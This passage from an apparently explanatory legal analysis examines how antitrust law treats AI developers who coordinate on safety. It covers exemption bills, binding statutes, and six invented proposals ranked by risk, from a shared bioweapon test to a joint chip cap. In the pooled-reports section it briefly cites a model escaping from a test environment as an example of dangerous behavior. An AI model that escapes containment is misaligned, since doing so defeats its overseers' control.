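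However, the bill's list of conduct it doesn't permit, such as price fixing, dividing markets and boycotts, applies only to information sharing. Developers could argue that agreeing to sell a model only to certain customers counts as "otherwise limiting" its release. They would still have to prove a pure safety purpose, but extending the list to agreements that delay or limit releases would be sensible.

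Most of the antitrust experts on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel opposed an exemption, for different reasons. One expected Congress to write an incoherent exemption, and another preferred guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can fix a law. A third thought regulation in advance was the best policy because the developers' incentives don't keep people safe. One dissenter wanted an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination, to avoid a slippery slope.

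Another option is to allow the talks but control how they are conducted. Hanley and Rao propose a structure for safety talks until Washington provides leadership, and Amodei's essay suggested that the government could mediate. Section 708 already provides most of the elements of a supervised process, including a government official as chair and a transcript.

### Binding rules instead of an agreement

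When a law applies to each company, the companies don't need to agree with each other. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), landlords argued that a rent control ordinance fixed prices. The Supreme Court held that the landlords hadn't agreed on anything by obeying it, so there was no Section 1 violation. Felstead (2026) similarly argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that if a statute required AI developers to stop when a model crossed a set capability threshold, the antitrust problem "would largely fall away". Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

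Two state laws require AI developers to disclose some safety information, but neither orders anyone to pause. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Developers would now gain little from promising one another to publish safety policies and report serious failures, at least for incidents these laws cover.

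The 2026 executive order asks, but does not require, developers to give the federal government access to new models for 30 days before release. Just Security notes that officials had reportedly considered 90 days, and that several developers might be willing to give more than 30 if their rivals did the same.

Suppose a developer that waits an extra 60 days on its own loses $5 million a day as customers switch to rivals, or $300 million in total. If all four developers wait, most of those customers have nowhere better to go, and each developer loses far less. The companies would want an agreement for this reason, and a court would distrust one for the same reason. A statute requiring a 90-day wait would impose the same delay on customers, but elected legislators would have decided on it and could repeal it.

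The government can compel a single company, as it did in June 2026 when it used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models for 18 days. Anthropic did not need to consult its rivals about the restriction.

Mandates cover only what the law demands, so coordinating on how to comply is still an agreement under antitrust law. The diesel carmakers were all subject to emissions law when they agreed not to clean exhaust better than it required. Developers could break antitrust law in the same way by agreeing to use the weakest test that SB 53 allows. A state or national law also can't bind foreign developers that don't sell there, although an agreement wouldn't bind them either.

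European law is similar. Article 101 doesn't apply to what a company does under a national law that leaves it no room to compete. If officials only encourage the conduct or make it easier, the company is still responsible.

### Whether a narrow exemption is worth having

The case for an exemption is strongest for warnings. Suppose a lawyer thinks that sending rivals a safety warning carries a 5% chance of a lawsuit costing $20 million to defend, and a 0.5% chance of a $300 million judgment. The expected cost is $1 million plus $1.5 million, or $2.5 million. Those odds are probably too pessimistic for a well-written warning, but most of the benefit goes to rivals and the public, so the company may stay silent even if the expected cost is much smaller.

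Agency guidance would leave the risk of private suits in place. Supporters who helped shape the bill point out in Just Security that the 2015 cybersecurity statute may not have changed much about what was legal, but it made the law far clearer. Congress passed that statute 20 months after the agencies issued their guidance, and AI models can change a great deal in that time.

Opponents can reply that the information sharing in question is mostly legal already. The developers share jailbreaks through the Frontier Model Forum, and OpenAI said it didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. This is a good reason not to treat the exemption as urgent, but a weaker reason not to pass one, since exempting conduct that is already lawful does consumers very little harm.

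The same reply doesn't work for a joint pause, because *Professional Engineers* leaves so little room for a safety defense. A pause with real commitments needs legislation or a section 708 agreement to be reasonably safe from antitrust liability. Exempting a pause could also do more damage than exempting other kinds of coordination, as the 1986 agreement suggests, and the Schiff–Banks bill would let the companies choose how long the delay lasts.

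The bill also wouldn't prevent the companies from being sued. The exemption is a defense that they must prove, and a judge usually can't settle a question about their purpose until both sides have seen the internal files. If an executive wrote in an e-mail that the delay would also save $2 billion in training costs, the subscribers will argue that saving money was more than an insubstantial part of the purpose.

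Congress would do better to treat warnings and joint testing separately from delays. It could exempt the first two on roughly the bill's terms. For delays, it could require approval by an official outside the industry, a published reason and an early expiry date. Alternatively, Congress could decide on a delay itself and impose it on all developers.

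## Six proposed safety commitments judged step by step

The six proposals below are invented, although several resemble things companies have done or discussed. The table ranks them from least to most risky under American law, based on how likely a court is to condemn each one and how much the companies could owe.

| Proposal | Is there an agreement? | Likely test | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standards body's test for help with biological weapons | Yes, within the body | Rule of reason | Low |
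| Pooled reports of dangerous model behavior | Yes | Rule of reason | Low if the reports leave out business plans |
| One vetting questionnaire for all accelerator and cloud suppliers | Yes, if they adopt it together | Probably rule of reason | Moderate |
| Public statements that "we will pause if the others do" | Disputed | Depends on what happens next | Moderate, or high if everyone then pauses |
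| A signed six-month halt by four developers | Yes | Possibly per se | High |
| A joint cap on chip deliveries to the largest AI projects | Yes | Probably per se | Highest |

### A shared test for help with biological weapons

Suppose a standards body publishes a test of how much a model helps a novice make a biological weapon. The members make an agreement when they adopt the test. If the body's procedures meet the conditions in the 2004 law on standards bodies, such as openness and balance, a court must judge its work under the rule of reason.

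Customers such as hospitals benefit because they can compare models by their scores on the same test. The harm would fall mainly on smaller developers. A test that costs $2 million to run would take up 0.02% of annual revenue for a developer with $10 billion and 20% for one with $10 million. If cloud companies then refused to host untested models, the small developer could argue that its rivals had used the standard to shut it out, as the steel makers shut out plastic pipe.

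Standards bodies normally protect themselves by publishing everything, but here the published test questions might teach harmful techniques, and developers could train their models to pass. The body could instead publish the method and the scoring, while an independent laboratory keeps the questions secret and tests every developer's models on the same terms.

The best way to lower the risk is to leave out a pass mark, so that the test only produces a score and each developer still decides what to release. If the body forbids members from releasing any model that scores above 40, competitors have agreed on which products to sell.

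The standards body can limit its liability to actual damages by filing a notice, but developers that rig its vote still face treble damages. Felstead's 2025 paper raises the possibility that an auditor shared by several developers could itself count as a standards body, though an auditor with four clients would struggle to show that its process was open and balanced. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, has asked the agencies to confirm that coordination on safety testing will ordinarily be judged under the rule of reason. Confirmation would help informal groups more than a recognized standards body, which already has that protection by statute.

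### Pooled reports of dangerous model behavior

Four developers agree to tell one another when a model does something dangerous, such as escaping from a test environment. This counts as an agreement under antitrust law, and a court would apply the rule of reason, as courts did when wallboard makers exchanged prices. Reports that describe only the behavior and the fix are unlikely to harm competition.

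The risk comes mostly from the agreement's other terms. Suppose members must keep each incident secret until everyone has fixed the flaw. A few weeks of secrecy protects the public, but indefinite secrecy would stop customers from learning which models are unsafe. The developers would then resemble the dentists who jointly withheld X-rays from insurers. A clause requiring every member to withdraw similar models after a report would be worse, because it would limit output.

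Statistics can also reveal more than the companies intend. If a developer reports 30 incidents in a month and a rate of 0.5 per million conversations, its rivals can work out that it handled 60 million conversations. The developers should share descriptions of incidents without the rates, or publish the rates so that customers can see them too.

No current protection covers the whole pool. The 2015 cybersecurity law covers only cyber threats. ICLE has asked for a new safe harbor for sharing information about cybersecurity threats, while the Competitive Enterprise Institute wants one for AI safety and security collaboration in general. Only the institute's proposal would clearly cover a warning that a model can help design a pathogen.

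The more likely failure is that nobody sends the warning. According to Just Security, employees of leading developers often say privately that their lawyers' antitrust concerns are a central reason they don't collaborate more. A form that a developer's lawyers have approved in advance would solve much of that problem, and a developer could start using one this month.

### One vetting questionnaire for all suppliers

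Suppose every maker of AI accelerators and every large cloud company asks buyers the same questions. Judge Wise treated the memory makers' allegedly near-identical questions as evidence of a secret deal to restrict supply. Suppliers that publish the questionnaire and explain who wrote it avoid much of that suspicion but can no longer deny having an agreement. A court would probably judge the agreement under the rule of reason and look closely at the questions.

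Suppliers have a good reason to ask a buyer how many chips it has ordered elsewhere. If closer checks start at 5,000 accelerators, a buyer that wants 10,000 could avoid them by ordering 2,500 from each of four suppliers. But the question is risky because each supplier would learn how much its rivals have sold to a named customer, which is the kind of information the DRAM cartel exchanged. An outside firm could instead add up the orders and tell the suppliers only when a buyer crosses the threshold.

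Another question for buyers is how large a model they plan to train, and when. Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent computing power to developers they compete with, so an honest answer could reveal a developer's release plans to a competitor. The cloud companies should keep the answers away from staff who build or sell models. They could also ask for a range instead of an exact figure.

The proposal is riskier because all the suppliers would use the questionnaire, so a buyer that refuses to answer an intrusive question would have nowhere else to go. A published template that each supplier can shorten, extend or ignore would catch nearly as many dangerous buyers. Each supplier would also have to decide for itself whether to sell.

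A business review letter suits this proposal well because the plan is specific, the suppliers haven't started it, and they have little to lose by making it public. A federal rule requiring the questions would be even better, because obeying it would not be an agreement.

### How proposals for a coordinated pause have changed

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

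Alaga and Schuett's 2023 proposal for coordinated pausing replaced the fixed period with a trigger, a failed test for dangerous capabilities. Developers would also agree not to publish related research during a pause. The companies would have to justify this restriction separately, although keeping a dangerous method from spreading is a good reason for it.

In June 2026 Anthropic's research institute said it expected Anthropic to slow down or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so", provided that it could verify this. In his September essay, Amodei asked for pacing instead of a halt. In his November essay, he called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", and his main proposal was legislation with speed limits on AI that improves itself.

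Leicht (2026) writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody yet knows what pacing would mean in practice. A plaintiff would therefore find an agreement to pause much easier to describe than an agreement to pace.

### Public statements that "we will pause if the others do"

If four developers each publish this sentence, they all keep their word whether all of them pause or none does. The statements alone therefore don't commit any company to doing anything.

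A start date would change that, because "We will stop training on March 1 if the others do" is a definite offer that rivals can accept, and on March 1 everyone can see whether they did. The more precise the statements are, the more closely they resemble the cinema manager's letter in *Interstate Circuit*, whose terms the distributors accepted by complying.

If nobody pauses, subscribers have lost nothing and can't recover damages. The FTC could treat the statements as an invitation to collude, although the case would be weak because they were addressed to lawmakers and the public. But if all four developers stop training in the same month, a judge could find an agreement, because each had already said that its decision depended on its rivals. The companies would then face nearly the same risk as if they had signed a contract.

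Anthropic's recent steps show a safer approach because neither depends on a rival. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), the company is delaying pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it in research to improve future models. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and asking Congress for that is protected lobbying.

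The drawback is that a company acting alone will usually do less. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the 14 days to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström may be right that 14 days is far too little, but antitrust law leaves a company free to do much more on its own.

Developers could lower the risk by making a pause depend on their own test results. A developer could say, "We will pause if our own model fails this test, whatever anyone else does, and we want Congress to require the same of every developer." That would express the same concern without asking rivals for a promise.

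### A signed six-month halt by four developers

In the fifth proposal, four developers sign a contract not to train any model above a set amount of computing power for six months. The contract proves that they agreed. LawAI's *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* says that joint refusals to produce certain products are usually illegal per se.

Felstead points out that any formal pause needs firm commitments, ways to check them and consequences for cheating, but that these same features prove the agreement and its terms. He thinks a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause that begins when a model fails a test. This halt would instead begin on a fixed date for everyone, and its computing threshold measures a model's size, which is only a rough guide to its danger.

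The halt would also affect the four companies differently. A company that had finished its largest training run the week before signing would have a new model to sell while the others waited. The subscribers could argue that the halt was designed to protect that company's lead, even if the developers said its purpose was safety.

After *Professional Engineers*, the danger of AI is no defense under the rule of reason. The developers might cite customers' trust as the benefit, but a company that wants a trustworthy model could ask for test results without wanting every developer to stop training.

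The developers couldn't say the federal government had encouraged them either. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Agreeing to audits carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing to halt, because an audited company can still release whatever it likes.

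European law would be no easier, since the halt would probably leave too little competition to qualify for an exemption. Law360 reported in September that the EU's antitrust chief sees competition as a way to reduce AI risk, which is the opposite of what the developers would have to argue.

#### What the halt could cost

These figures are invented. Suppose 50 million subscribers each pay $20 a month, or $6 billion over six months. If the halt makes the service worth 5% less than it would have been, each subscriber loses $1 a month and the total loss is $300 million. Treble damages are $900 million.

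Any one of the four developers could owe all of it. If the other three settled for $60 million each, the court would subtract their $180 million after trebling, so the last developer would still face $720 million.

The result depends heavily on what the subscribers can prove.

| What the subscribers prove | Loss | Trebled |
|---|---|---|
| 5% less value for six months | $300 million | $900 million |
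| The same, but the agreement caused only two of the six months | $100 million | $300 million |
| 5% less value for six months, but only for the 40% who would have used the improvement | $120 million | $360 million |
| 1% less value for six months | $60 million | $180 million |
| No loss | $0 | $0 |

The last row is a realistic possibility, because the subscribers have to prove some loss even if the halt is illegal per se.

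The timing makes this harder because a developer that stops training in January keeps selling its existing models. Its subscribers lose something only when the next model arrives late, perhaps the following autumn.

The subscribers would also need to sue as a class. Each person's loss over six months is $6, or $18 trebled, so almost nobody would sue alone. If the judge decided that losses varied too much between subscribers for a single trial, the $900 million claim could end without a ruling on whether the halt was legal.

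The developers still shouldn't treat zero damages as a win, because the court could end the halt and order them to pay the subscribers' attorneys. If they signed because they thought the next six months were unusually dangerous, losing the halt in the second month might matter more to them than the money.

Better drafting, such as tying the halt to a failed test instead of a fixed date, would help only a little. For a firm halt, the developers need a supervised agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act or a statute that orders everyone to stop.

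### A joint cap on chips for the largest AI projects

In the last proposal, accelerator and memory makers agree to limit how many chips they deliver to any AI project above a certain size. This doesn't require the developers' consent, so it may be the most effective way to slow their projects. It is also the proposal most like an ordinary cartel, because rival sellers would be agreeing to supply less to particular customers. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are already defending a suit that accuses them of restricting supply.

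The suppliers' best argument is that total output need not fall, because chips that the largest projects couldn't buy would go to hospitals, phone makers and smaller AI companies, perhaps at lower prices. That might well happen, but a court applying the per se rule wouldn't consider it. Under the rule of reason, the largest projects would still be the harmed customers.

The suppliers would also need to enforce the cap. If a project may receive 100,000 accelerators in total, each supplier has to know how many the others have delivered. Exchanging those figures would recreate the sales checks the DRAM cartel used. An outside firm could keep each supplier's figures secret from the others, but the companies would still have agreed to limit sales.

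The damages could be much larger than for a training halt, and easier to prove because the buyers would have invoices. Suppose, again with invented figures, that five projects spend $50 billion a year on chips and the cap raises their prices by 10%. They would overpay by $5 billion a year, which trebles to $15 billion, nearly 17 times the $900 million in the training example. Each buyer would also have lost enough to justify suing alone.

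The cap could also lead to criminal charges. Prosecutors could describe it as a kind of market allocation because the suppliers would be deciding together how much each customer may buy. Prosecutors might decline to bring charges because the suppliers' purpose was safety, but executives shouldn't rely on that.

A much safer version would have each supplier report large orders to a government agency, which could decide whether to limit them. The government already uses export controls to restrict chip sales abroad. Limiting deliveries to projects inside the United States would probably need new legislation, but a supplier that obeyed such a law would not be making an agreement with its rivals.

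### Where informed lawyers would disagree

Some lawyers would rank the training halt last, below the chip cap. The halt covers nearly all the companies that can build the most advanced models, so customers couldn't get a better one elsewhere, while capped chips would still reach other buyers. The chip cap seems worse mainly because it targets particular customers and could bring criminal charges and very large damages. A lawyer who expects the courts to accept that the chips went to other buyers could reasonably rank the halt last instead.

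They would also disagree about whether judges have enough experience with such halts to call this one illegal per se. The answer is unlikely to change the result, because a general halt would probably fail under the rule of reason too. But a per se ruling would make the case much cheaper, since the subscribers could skip most of the argument about markets and benefits.

The conditional statements are harder to rank by antitrust risk. A lawyer who thinks an agreement requires a definite commitment would rank them below the questionnaire, because a statement with no date restricts nobody. A lawyer who gives weight to *Interstate Circuit* would rank them close to the signed halt.

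The two safest proposals could also swap ranks depending on the developer's size. A small developer's lawyer would worry more about the biological weapons test, since a test that rivals control could shut the company out of the market. For a large developer, the pooled reports would be the greater worry, because engineers write them every week and one careless message could reveal a release date. Neither concern is a good reason to abandon a proposal, since the companies can fix both problems without help from Congress.
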